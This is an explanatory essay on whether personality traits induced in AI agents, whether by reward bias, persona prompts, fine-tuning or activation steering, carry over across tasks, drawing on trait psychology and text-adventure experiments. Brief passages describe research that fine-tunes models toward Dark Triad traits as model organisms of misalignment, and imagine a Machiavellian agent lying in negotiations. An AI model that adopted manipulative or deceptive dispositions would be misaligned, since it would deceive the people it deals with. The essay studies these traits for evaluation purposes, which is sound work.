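# Do personality traits given to AI agents become general dispositions, or only change behaviour in particular environments?

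## Personality traits, learning agents and the question of transfer

Some researchers now give artificial agents (programs that choose actions to reach a goal) personality traits from human psychology and record how the agents' behaviour changes. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, did this with agents that play text adventure games, in which the player reads a description of a place and types a command. In one game, Zork1, an agent with a high setting for openness (curiosity and a taste for novelty) averaged 1.20 visits to places far from the start over its last 50 play-throughs in training, while an agent with a low setting averaged 0.30. The two agents hardly differed close to the start.

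It is natural to call the agent that explored more "open". If a person is open, one can guess at things far from any game, such as what they read or how they respond to strangers. It is much less clear what one can infer about an agent that must haggle over a price or repair code. This is the question of transfer, which is whether a trait that experimenters induced or measured in one environment appears in another. According to *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), earlier work on language models mostly addressed the narrower question of whether a model keeps up a personality when researchers reword the prompt, prolong the conversation or try to make it break character. A personality could persist under all of these conditions and still have no effect on behaviour in a different task.

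### What a trait is, and how a questionnaire scores it

Noba's *Personality Traits*, a textbook chapter by the psychologists Ed Diener and Richard Lucas, sets three conditions for a trait. People must behave somewhat consistently across situations, so that someone talkative at home tends to be talkative at work. Their behaviour must also stay fairly stable over the years, and it must differ from person to person. Walking on two legs is consistent and stable, but it isn't a trait because nearly everyone does it. Traits also come in degrees, with most people scoring near the middle of the scale between "introvert" and "extravert".

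In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English words that describe people, assuming that any important difference between people will have a word for it. Psychologists then used factor analysis to look for words that go together. This statistical method finds a few underlying dimensions behind many overlapping descriptions. The best-known and most widely accepted result is the Big Five list of traits.

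| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Low scorers tend to be |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, untraditional | down-to-earth, with narrow interests |
| Conscientiousness | organised, punctual, persevering | careless, fonder of impulse than of planning |
| Extraversion | talkative, fond of company | aloof, happier with a quiet evening |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, forgiving, compliant | quick to assert their rights, manipulative, rude |
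| Neuroticism | worried by small things, insecure | calm, secure |

The five are mostly independent, so a person's extraversion tells an observer little about their neuroticism.

The Dark Triad is a separate set of three antisocial traits, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism, which share callousness and a readiness to manipulate people. Machiavellianism also involves planning, building alliances and protecting one's reputation. Psychopathy involves impulsiveness, and narcissism involves a grandiose view of oneself. Machiavellianism is hard to observe because a strategic manipulator may behave impeccably where bad conduct would damage their reputation, so the same trait can produce quite different behaviour in different situations.

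Psychologists usually measure traits by asking people about themselves. The Mini-IPIP, a 20-item questionnaire reprinted in the Noba chapter, has four statements for each of the Big Five. The extraversion statements are about being the life of the party, talking to many different people at parties, not talking a lot, and keeping in the background. The respondent rates each from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Since the last two describe an introvert, the scorer subtracts those ratings from 6 before adding up all four. Someone who answers 4, 4, 2 and 3 gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 on a scale from 4 to 20, where 14 to 16 counts as high. The reversed statements also help correct for people who agree with whatever they read. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John put equal numbers of statements in each direction on every scale so that this tendency cancels out.

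Such a score is meant to predict behaviour. Conscientious students tend to get better grades, probably because they study hard and finish work on time. A large replication project, which the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Most Links Between Personality Traits and Life Outcomes Are Replicable, Study Shows*, found that published links between traits and outcomes such as marital stability and success at work are reasonably accurate. But these predictions concern averages. Noba points out that someone who talks constantly at one party may say nothing in class. The tendency shows only across many occasions of different kinds, so behaviour in one adventure game is weak evidence of a trait, even if the effect is large.

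Soto and John describe a further complication, a trade-off between breadth and precision. Conscientiousness is a broad trait and predicts many things. Organisation, one part of it, predicts fewer things, but it predicts those closely related to it more accurately. Experimenters who induce a trait in an agent nearly always name the result with the broad word. An agent that has acquired only a tendency to choose unexplored exits may then be called "open", and people may make predictions about it that this tendency cannot support.

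### Two kinds of agent

The agents in Zork1 learn by reinforcement, which means trial, error and reward. At each turn the agent is in some state (where the player stands and what the player carries), takes an action, and sometimes receives points. Over thousands of turns it learns to estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, which is called a Q-value. Opening a window may earn no points immediately but still have a high Q-value, because the rooms behind it hold points. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A simple policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, while others choose partly at random but favour actions with high Q-values. The agent learns all these estimates from the game's rewards, and that training gives them no meaning in a price negotiation.

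A large language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine how it responds to any input. A programmer turns the model into an agent by adding software that supplies a goal and tools and runs the model in a loop. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides such a run into steps. At each step the model produces its reasoning, a message and calls to tools, which might open a file or run a program. The software then adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The loop needs no Q-values. The policy consists of the weights and whatever text the model has before it, so changing either one changes how the agent acts. Transfer is also much easier to test than with an agent that has learned a single game, because one model can bargain over a price and write code without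 further training.

### Four places where a trait can sit

An agent can acquire a trait at several points in this system, and where it does so determines what else must carry over to a new task for the trait to carry over.

Lim and colleagues add the trait as a bias on the agent's choices, separate from the values it learns (Q-values). A program trained to recognise personality in text rates each possible command as high, low or neutral in the chosen trait. The method then raises the Q-values of commands rated high and lowers those of commands rated low. For example, if the agent has learned a value of 5.0 for reading a leaflet and 4.6 for opening a window, and opening the window rates high in openness, an adjustment of 1 raises its value to 5.6 and makes it the favoured choice. Reversing the sign of the adjustment gives an agent low in openness. Removing the rating program removes the bias,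 but the agent may already have learned different things because the bias led it into different situations.

The easiest way to give a language model a trait is to describe it in the prompt, the instructions the model reads before it starts. A description of a personality in the prompt is called a persona prompt. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, built theirs from seven pairs of opposite adjectives and nine levels of intensity. Their prompt for low agreeableness begins "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful". *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* uses a similar method with only three levels per trait.

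In that 2026 work, even a neutral personality has a description, which lists the adjectives from both ends of each scale, so every agent receives one. A persona prompt affects a model only while it is in its context. It doesn't change the weights, so the model responds as it did before once an operator deletes the prompt.

Fine-tuning puts the trait into the model's weights. The experimenter trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, and afterwards the model needs no description of the personality. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment of this type with very small training sets drawn from psychological questionnaires. The set for Machiavellianism combined two questionnaires, of 20 and 16 items. The researchers made 56 variants from seven commercial and open models. Each model had one variant for each Dark Triad trait, one for all three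 traits together, and an opposite for each of these four.

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without changing its prompt or weights. It alters the activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters record activations for responses that show a trait and for responses that show its opposite, average each group and take the difference. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations at one layer while the model is answering, and can turn the effect up, down or off. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer steering to fine-tuning: a developer cannot simply combine a model trained for extraversion with one trained for conscientiousness to get both traits. In *Linear Personality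 Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), however, the effect of steering depended strongly on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode it.

Finally, a model may show traits in its default behaviour that no experimenter meant to give it. Zhao and colleagues looked for such traits in records of agents working on many kinds of task, and defined a trait as a tendency that recurs across tasks and distinguishes one agent from another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3, for example, ranked as the most "planful" of the 80 models they compared.

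Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such records. In Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026), seven models were each questioned ten times. Their answers were fairly stable, and they described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 human respondents did. But Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between agents' self-reported extraversion and how energetic their language was (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Energetic language is only a rough counterpart of extraversion, so some mismatch was to be expected. Still, *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites several other studies that compared self-report with behaviour trait by trait and found the same disconnection. A persona that raises a model's questionnaire score has therefore not yet been shown to change the model's behaviour.

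Whether a trait is in an agent's fine-tuned weights or its prompt does not determine how widely it affects behaviour. Fine-tuned weights stay with the model in every environment, and an operator can reuse a prompt across environments, but either may change behaviour in some tasks and not in others.

### Three candidate answers

An induced profile, meaning a trait or set of traits that experimenters have given an agent, could turn out to be any of three things:

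- A general disposition shows itself in most situations relevant to the trait, including ones unlike those in which the experimenters induced it.
- A conditional disposition is a stable pattern of the form "in situations of type A the agent does X, in situations of type B it does Y".
- A local shift is a change in behaviour that appears in one environment, or a narrow family of them, and nowhere else.

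This difference matters to anyone who relies on an agent in a new setting. Keluskar and colleagues tested their low-agreeableness prompt on language-model agents in several kinds of work. On coding tasks, the agents became far less accommodating towards each other, but the amount of work they completed did not change significantly for three of the four models. When the agents bargained as buyer and seller, the prompt cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 37% to 1% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A company that had tested the prompt only on coding, and checked only the finished code, would have had no warning that it could disrupt negotiations.

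If the profile is a general disposition, a modest number of varied tests is enough to predict fairly well how the agent will behave in the next setting. If it is a conditional disposition, the tester can still predict behaviour, but has to know which features of a situation matter (such as an opponent or a chance to cheat unnoticed) and whether the new setting has them. If the profile only shifts behaviour locally, earlier tests do not help to predict behaviour in a new setting, and the agent has to be tested again where it will work.

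An operator may reject a usable model because someone once induced manipulative play in a game. The opposite mistake, trusting a trait in situations where it was not tested, is probably more dangerous. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, developers want a specific and consistent persona for products such as therapy assistants. A developer might establish that such an assistant is warm and patient in ordinary conversation, and then depend on that warmth with a user in crisis, which the tests did not cover.

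## General dispositions, conditional dispositions and local shifts

The therapy assistant's average warmth in ordinary conversation does not show how it will treat a user in crisis, because a general disposition, a conditional disposition and a local shift can all produce the same average. Telling them apart requires observing several agents in several situations and having a way to divide up their behaviour.

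### Dividing behaviour into parts

Suppose an experimenter runs a number of agents through a number of games, several times each, and counts exploratory actions, such as commands that lead into an unvisited room. Each count is the sum of five parts:

behaviour = overall mean + agent effect + situation effect + agent-by-situation interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average over all agents and all games. The agent effect is the difference between one agent's average and that mean. The situation effect is the difference between one game's average and that mean. For example, every agent explores more on a large map. The interaction is the difference between one agent's average in one game and the sum of the overall mean and the two effects. For example, an agent that generally explores little may consistently explore a lot in a game where other agents explore little. Noise is the variation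 in an agent's behaviour when it plays the same game repeatedly.

| | Agent effect | Interaction | Expected in an untested situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | large | small by comparison | about the same shift as before |
| Conditional disposition | any size, even zero | large, and tied to a feature that several situations share | depends on whether the feature is present |
| Local shift | small, once the tests cover many situations | large in one environment or a narrow family | little or no shift |

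The situation effect can be large or small under all three, because it moves every agent alike.

Each agent has to play each game more than once to separate the interaction between agent and game from noise. Even then, the interaction alone does not distinguish a conditional disposition from a local shift, because both appear in it. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to identify which situations produce the interaction, then test whether new situations of the same type produce it too.

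### Three profiles with the same average

In an invented example, an experimenter gives each of three copies of an agent a different induced profile and has each copy play four games. The figures are changes in exploratory actions per ten moves, compared with the unmodified agent in the same game. Subtracting the unmodified agent's behaviour removes the overall mean and the situation effect. There are enough runs to make noise negligible.

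| Profile | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| One-game | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Split | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The interaction is each figure minus the average for its profile. It is zero in every game for the even profile, +0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 for the one-game profile, and +0.4, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 for the split profile. Neither the one-game agent nor the split agent showed a rise of 0.2 in any of the four games, although that is the rise a reader would expect in a fifth game from the averages alone.

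The even profile fits a general disposition. But if all four games are text adventures, the result supports only a disposition to explore in text adventures.

The one-game profile fits a local shift, but it also fits a conditional disposition whose condition is met only in Game 1. Perhaps Game 1 is the only game with an opponent, and the agent explores to get away from it. Testing the agent in other games with opponents would show whether this is the case. Classifying a change as a local shift is therefore always somewhat provisional, because someone may later find a feature that brings the behaviour back in other games.

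For the split profile, suppose that Games 1 and 2 allow unlimited moves while Games 3 and 4 stop after a fixed number. The agent then explores more than usual when moves are unlimited and less when they are limited. The experimenter has fitted this description after seeing the results, and can nearly always find something that two games out of four have in common. The agent should first play the same games again. If the pattern vanishes, it was noise. If it persists, the experimenter should choose new games and write down the predictions beforehand, +0.6 where moves are unlimited and −0.2 where they are limited. If these predictions come true, the profile is a conditional disposition. If the pattern recurs in the original games but not in the new ones, the experimenter has found several local shifts.

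### Consistency of level and consistency of rank

Behaviour can be consistent in level or in rank. An agent is consistent in level if it shows a behaviour to the same degree in every situation. A group of agents is consistent in rank if those that show the behaviour more than others in one situation also do so in other situations. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) illustrates the difference with an extravert who talks less in a seminar than at a party but may still talk more than the others in the seminar.

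Agents can keep the same ranking across tasks even if their levels change, and one agent's level can stay constant while the ranking changes. Suppose one agent asks eight questions in a negotiation and three in a coding task, while another asks five and one. Both levels fall, but the ranking stays the same. If the first agent instead asks five questions in both tasks, while the second asks three in the negotiation and seven in the coding task, the first agent's level is constant but the ranking reverses.

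*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a personality questionnaire before and after telling them that they were in a place, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through an event, such as a divorce. For AutoGen, a software framework for agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, self-reported conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, on a scale with a maximum of 60. The same model without the framework typically fell by about 2 points. These are changes in level. If every persona fell by 20 points, a persona with high conscientiousness would still score above one with low conscientiousness, by the same margin as before.

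Transfer is mostly a question of whether the difference between an agent with the trait and one without it persists across environments. The trait's absolute level also matters when an operator needs a fixed standard. For example, an assistant may remain warmer than its rivals in a crisis but still be too cold for the user.

Researchers measure consistency of rank by correlating the agents' scores in one situation with their scores in another. Adding the same amount to everyone's score in one situation leaves the correlation unchanged, so the situation effect drops out. If the scores have about the same spread in each situation, and interactions and noise in one are unrelated to those in the other, the correlation r has a simple meaning:

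r = agent variance / (agent variance + interaction variance + noise variance)

It is the share of the differences among agents in a single situation that comes from what they are like in general.

### The dispute over human traits

Psychologists have argued for about a century over the size of this number in people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to deceive in a variety of settings and compared each child's honesty across them. If honesty were a strong general trait, the same children should have cheated everywhere, but the correlations between settings were low. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that later searches for consistency were just as discouraging, and that psychologists now widely accept that the typical correlation is low but above zero.

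In 1968, Walter Mischel used these results to challenge the whole field. Mischel reviewed studies that included Hartshorne and May's and, Fleeson reports, consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. A "personality coefficient" of 0.30 became shorthand for the problem. With a correlation that low, the most talkative person at a party is probably not the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits do not exist, and some philosophers used the same experiments to argue against the traditional idea of character.

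In more recent estimates, too, most of the variation in how people express the Big Five from moment to moment is within each person. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) cites findings that differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variance.

These figures are a useful standard for AI agents. If an induced profile shows up only weakly from one task to the next, that does not by itself make it weaker than human personality, since human traits do little better on single occasions.

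### What averaging can rescue

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that single acts are the wrong thing to predict. A person is sometimes a little shyer than usual and sometimes a little less shy. As W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, explains, these variations tend to cancel out in an average, which makes the average more predictable than any one act. A formula older than the dispute, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the gain. If the correlation between single situations is r, and a researcher averages each person's behaviour over k situations and again over k other situations of the same sort, then

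correlation between the two averages = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.30, this is 0.46 with two situations, 0.68 with five and about 0.81 (3 / 3.7) with ten. Averaging raises the value by shrinking the interaction and the noise, without making the people any more consistent. The agent effect does not shrink because it is the same in every situation.

The same assumptions give the correlation between an average over k situations and behaviour in one new situation, which is r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.30 and ten situations, it is only 0.49. Adding more situations cannot raise it above the square root of r, which is 0.55. One earlier observation therefore accounts for 9% of the variance among people in the new situation, ten observations for 24%, and an unlimited number for 30%. The other 70% comes from the interaction and noise of the new situation itself, so averaging over other situations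 cannot predict it.

So Epstein's reply works for predicting how someone will act over the long run. W. W. Norton's chapter argues that this is usually the kind of prediction people want, such as when they call a friend conscientious or choose a roommate or an employee. A company also wants this kind of prediction if it needs to know how polite an agent will be over thousands of routine conversations. The therapy assistant's developer needs a different kind, because their worry is about one type of conversation.

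Artificial agents make it much easier to average over repeated runs, but averaging over different situations is as hard as ever. Suppose the agent variance is 3, the interaction variance 4 and the noise variance 3, so that r = 0.30. Running every agent a hundred times in each game almost eliminates the noise and raises r to about 3/7, or 0.43. Even a million runs would not raise it above 3/7, because the interaction between agent and game is the same on every run. Only more varied situations can average it out. The formula also holds only for the kinds of situations included in the averages, so consistent results across ten text adventures can't be used to predict how an agent will haggle over a price.

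### Profiles of the form "if ... then"

Mischel and Shoda object that averaging a person's behaviour across situations treats the interaction between person and situation as error, when it may be the most distinctive thing about the person. They compare averaging to describing the weather only by its climate. It is true and useful that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who stopped there would never learn to forecast tomorrow's weather.

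Their evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression in five situations: a peer teased or threatened the child, a peer made a friendly approach, an adult warned the child, an adult imposed a time-out, or an adult praised the child. The researchers scored each child's behaviour relative to the norm for that situation, which removes the situation effect. They then correlated each child's five scores from one set of occasions with the same child's five scores from a separate set. These correlations don't depend on the child's overall level, so the agent effect is removed too, leaving only interaction and noise. If the interaction were just error, the correlations would average zero.

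The children's patterns of behaviour across situations were moderately stable at best, with a mean stability of 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. Another was most aggressive, relative to the norm, when a peer was friendly. Among the three unpleasant situations alone, the patterns still held for verbal aggression (0.48) and compliance (0.45), but not for whining or prosocial talk. These results show that people have conditional dispositions, but predictions of a child's prosocial talk from that child's own earlier pattern would often be wrong.

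Earlier studies had mostly compared places and activities, such as woodworking or the dining hall. Mischel and Shoda point out that a pattern tied to woodworking, even a very stable one, does little to predict behaviour anywhere else, which makes it a local shift in the terms used here. To find features that would recur in many places, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular campers and collected the qualifications they added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. Teasing can happen during woodworking or at dinner, so a pattern tied to teasing can help predict behaviour in both.

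For an AI agent, "Zork1" and "a coding task" are labels like "woodworking" at a children's camp. Features such as an opponent with conflicting interests, a limit on moves or an unobserved chance to cheat might turn out to be more useful. But the features that matter for children's behaviour at a camp may not be the ones that matter for a language model's, so experimenters have to test which are relevant.

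A conditional pattern may also explain why people see themselves as consistent even when their behaviour correlates only weakly across situations. Mischel and Shoda went back to earlier observations of how conscientiously 63 Carleton College students behaved in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who saw themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then profiles were much more stable. The correlation measuring this stability was near 0.5 for them and trivial for students who saw themselves as variable.

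### Traits as distributions of behaviour

Fleeson argues that both sides were right about different things. In these studies, people carry a small electronic device for a few weeks and rate several times a day, from 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable and so on they are being at that moment. This gives each person a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A typical person's scores varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as the person's mood did. Yet people's averages were stable, with a correlation of around 0.9 between one week and another.

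It is easy to read too much into that figure of 0.9, because one week of a person's life contains much the same mixture of work, meals and company as the next. A stable average over the same mixture shows that the person has not changed, but not how they would behave in a different one. Similarly, a stable average over two batches of customer-service calls does not show how an agent would behave outside customer service.

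Whole Trait Theory, which Fleeson later developed with Eranda Jayawickreme, defines a trait as this distribution and the processes that generate it, such as goals, beliefs and ways of reading a situation. An extravert who wants to make friends at a party and to learn something in a seminar will behave differently in each because the goals differ. On this view, a person can have both general and conditional dispositions. The centre of the distribution gives the agent effect, and the person's goals and beliefs produce a stable interaction around it.

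Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They gave an agent the same persona prompts in four kinds of conversation, two of which could end with or without an agreement. When two agents had to decide which artworks to save first from a burning museum, highly extraverted agents reached agreement in 80% of cases and introverted ones in 40%. When the agent was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller, extraverted agents reached agreement in only 10% of cases and introverted ones in 20%. Han and colleagues interpret these results as coherent adjustment to the situation rather than random fluctuation.

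The agreement rates don't provide enough evidence for that interpretation. Every reported rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. If so, the reversal in the refund dispute is the difference between one agreement and two. Even the gap between eight agreements and four would arise by chance about one time in six if extraversion had no effect. Whole Trait Theory predicts variation between contexts, but noise also produces it, so repeated runs are even more necessary for testing this theory than for testing one that predicts no variation.

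### Absent, or only masked?

An agent with an induced trait may behave in a new setting exactly like an agent without one, either because the trait is absent there or because something prevents it from showing. Philosophers have discussed the same problem for dispositions such as fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that they usually describe a disposition by its stimulus and its manifestation. For example, a fragile glass breaks (manifestation) when something strikes it (stimulus). On the simplest account, an object has a disposition if it would produce the manifestation whenever the stimulus occurred. But packing material can mask a glass's fragility. The wrapped glass would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile.

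Something can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. If someone who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish whenever they hear the distinctive sound it makes when struck, the dish breaks when struck but isn't fragile. Similarly, an agent may wander widely because the only points in a game are in distant rooms. Comparing it with an unmodified agent in the same game guards against mistaking this wandering for openness.

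With agents like those of Lim and colleagues, an experimenter can sometimes observe masking directly. In the earlier example, the bias was enough to make the agent open a window instead of reading a leaflet. Suppose that in another game the agent has learned a value of 9.0 for reading the leaflet. The bias still raises the value of opening the window to 5.6, but an agent that takes the action with the highest value now reads the leaflet. It behaves like an agent with no bias, but the experimenter can see the bias in the stored numbers. A fine-tuned language model has no separate number for the bias, so a claim of masking needs other evidence.

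Some situations would hide almost any trait. Cautious and daring drivers both stop at a red light, and an agent with only one legal command has no way to show curiosity. If agents with and without a trait behave the same in such a situation, that is not evidence against the trait, because the situation is not relevant to it.

Any failure to show a trait can be explained away by calling the trait "masked". Many philosophers define fragility as a disposition to break when struck, other things being equal. Critics reply that "other things being equal" may empty the definition of content, because it could then mean only that the glass would break if struck, unless it didn't. The claim that an agent is Machiavellian except where something suppressed its Machiavellianism has the same defect.

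Independent evidence for a mask can make the claim about the trait testable again. Whoever proposes a mask should be able to identify it without referring to the failure it is supposed to explain. It might be a limit on moves or an instruction to follow a fixed script. They should then remove it and see whether the trait returns. If it does, the mask was the right explanation. If the agent still does not explore after the limit is removed, either the trait was absent or the proposer has picked the wrong mask and needs to run another test.

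There should be a limit to how often an agent's failure to show a trait can be explained away, even when each explanation is well supported. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that an object has a disposition if it would produce the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. A wrapped glass still counts as fragile because it would break in enough other cases. On this account, an agent whose trait is genuinely masked in most relevant situations does not have a general disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the serious difficulty that nobody has a clear way to count or weigh the cases. For AI agents, the people who assemble the tests weigh the cases, whether they mean to or not. A curious agent will look more generally curious if nine games reward wandering and one punishes it than if there are five of each.

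Other philosophers say that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, not simply when struck. On this view, the glass has a conditional disposition rather than a masked general one. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the mask is known, so an experimenter can concentrate on finding the masks without deciding which description is right.

Some of the conditions that affect whether a trait shows may be ones no experimenter would think to list. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories with no moral bearing, such as one about a foul smell, before simple moral choices with a clearly better option. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the better option by an average of 30 percentage points. Unpleasant and neutral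 stories differed in effect by at most 9 points in any of the models, so most of the fall came from having any story there at all. A persona might likewise fail to show for reasons unrelated to the task. Experimenters would miss this if they only repeated one fixed prompt, however many times, without varying the irrelevant details from run to run.

### A trait or a skill

An agent may also behave similarly in two environments because it has carried over a skill. Here, "trait" means which available actions an agent tends to choose, and "skill" means how well it can carry them out. The two are hard to separate in the usual measurements. An agent trained to be open in one adventure game may visit more rooms in a second game because it is curious, or because it has learned which commands open doors. A curious agent may also visit fewer rooms than a less curious one because it walks into danger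 and the game ends early.

In working agents, traits and skills can be mistaken for each other, and they can also be correlated. For instance, the models that Zhao and colleagues scored as more planful tended to succeed more often at their tasks.

Training a second agent on the opposite profile helps to distinguish a transferred skill from a difference in preference. Suppose an experimenter trains one agent to be high in openness and another to be low in it, and both practise opening doors. If both visit more rooms than an untrained agent in the second game, and by the same amount, they have transferred a skill. If the high-openness agent visits more rooms than the untrained agent and the low-openness agent visits fewer, a difference in preference is the more likely cause, provided that both are equally able to reach the rooms.

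It also helps to record both what agents attempt and what they achieve. A Machiavellian agent that lies badly in every negotiation may earn no more than an honest one. Someone who compared only their profits would conclude that the trait had not transferred, even though the false statements in the transcripts show that it had.

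## Openness and Machiavellianism in agents trained on text adventure games

Lim and colleagues tested personality profiles in text adventure games using PANDA (Personality-Adapted Neural Decision Agents), a method that gives an agent a high or low setting on one of eight traits, the Big Five and the Dark Triad. They compared the resulting 16 profiles with an agent that had none. High openness raised the agents' scores and low openness lowered them, while Machiavellianism made little difference. Whether any agent became open beyond the game it had learned to play depends on where PANDA applies the trait and what these games reward.

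### The games and the list of commands

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, prepared the games for research on moral behaviour. Their collection, Jiminy Cricket, has 25 text adventures by the 1980s game company Infocom. The settings include a circus, an undersea research station and, in Zork1, an underground empire full of treasure. The player earns points by solving puzzles and advancing the story. A person needs several hours to finish a game.

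Players can type anything, which makes choosing a command very hard for a program. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimate that a game like Zork1 has around 100 trillion possible commands per turn. They use a small language model, trained on transcripts of other games, to first propose a list of plausible commands, and Lim and colleagues adopted this method. In one Zork1 scene, the player is up a tree beside a nest holding a jewelled egg, and the list had 35 commands, including "take egg", "break egg", "eat nest" and "down".

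The agent chooses only from this list, so it cannot show a trait through a command missing from the list. This matters most for the antisocial traits. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained the language model in their main agent to propose fewer harmful commands. If PANDA uses that version, agents with a Dark Triad profile had fewer chances to act on it.

### Labelling commands by trait

Lim and colleagues trained the classifier, the program that rates commands for a trait, on sentences written by GPT-4. They first had GPT-4 turn the statements in a Big Five questionnaire and a Dark Triad questionnaire into ten descriptions for each of the eight traits, five of high scorers and five of low scorers. GPT-4 also listed 300 everyday places, such as a living room or a factory floor. For every pairing of a description with a place, it then wrote five sentences about what such a person might do there,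 which gives 80 × 300 × 5 = 120,000 labelled sentences. In the living room, someone high in openness designs "a unique piece of artwork" for the wall, while someone low in openness always sits "in the same spot on the couch".

The researchers used these sentences to fine-tune Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, as the classifier. It correctly classified 100% and 96% of the statements in the two questionnaires its training data was based on, and 83% of those in a third. On essays by people whose traits were known, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing between high, neutral and low.

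None of these tests used game commands, and some of the paper's examples suggest that the labels don't fit games closely. The paper gives "get ruby" as an example of high narcissism and "ask bly about private matter" as an example of high Machiavellianism, but almost any player might type either. The method is especially poorly suited to Machiavellianism because the classifier rates one move at a time, and a manipulative plan can consist of moves that each look harmless.

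### From a label to a choice

The bias on the agent's choices has a simple formula:

Q′ = Q + γC

Q is the learned value of a command, and C is +1, 0 or −1 for a high, neutral or low rating. The size of γ sets the strength of the bias, and its sign determines whether the profile is high or low. The agent then draws a command at random using the softmax, which makes each command's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

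The softmax formula in the paper contains Q where Q′ belongs. Taken literally, it would mean that the classifier had no influence on any choice, which cannot be right, because agents with opposite profiles behaved differently. It is very probably a misprint. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose method PANDA adapts, change the values before the agent draws. The appendix of the PANDA paper lists a "policy shaping condition weight" of 2, which is almost certainly the size of γ. (The same list has a γ of 0.9, but that is the discount on future rewards.)

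In an invented example, the agent can open a window, read a leaflet or wait. The classifier rates these as high, neutral and low in openness.

| Command | Learned value | C | Chance with no bias | Chance with γ = 1 | Chance with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 5.0 | +1 | 29% | 58% | 81% |
| Read leaflet | 5.5 | 0 | 48% | 35% | 18% |
| Wait | 4.8 | −1 | 24% | 6% | 1% |

The bias multiplies the odds of opening the window rather than reading the leaflet by 2.7 when γ is 1 and by 7.4 when γ is 2, whatever the learned values are. If those odds are low enough to begin with, the agent will still rarely open the window. Suppose the agent learns that the leaflet leads to a treasure, and the learned value of reading it rises to 12.0. The agent then opens the window about once in 1,100 tries with no bias and about once in 150 with γ at 2. The classifier gives the same bonus as before,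 but the agent reads the leaflet more than 99% of the time with or without it.

The trait should therefore survive learning mainly where acting on it loses little reward. With a discount of 0.9, a reward is worth a tenth less for each turn of delay. Suppose that taking a treasure has a learned value of 15. Looking into a side room for one turn and then taking the treasure is worth 13.5. If these are the only two commands, an agent with no bias takes the detour 18% of the time, and an agent with a bonus of 2 for the detour takes it 62% of the time. A command that loses the treasure for good has a far lower value, and a bonus of 2 cannot make up the difference.

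Hendrycks and colleagues had effectively banned any command that their classifier rated immoral, by subtracting 10 from its value, which divides its odds by about 22,000. Because the classifier made mistakes, the ban only cut their measure of immoral behaviour from 3.13 to 1.90. With perfect labels, taken from the games' own annotations, the measure fell to 0.13. A personality classifier that mislabels commands should weaken a trait in the same way, and PANDA also shifts the odds much less than this ban did.

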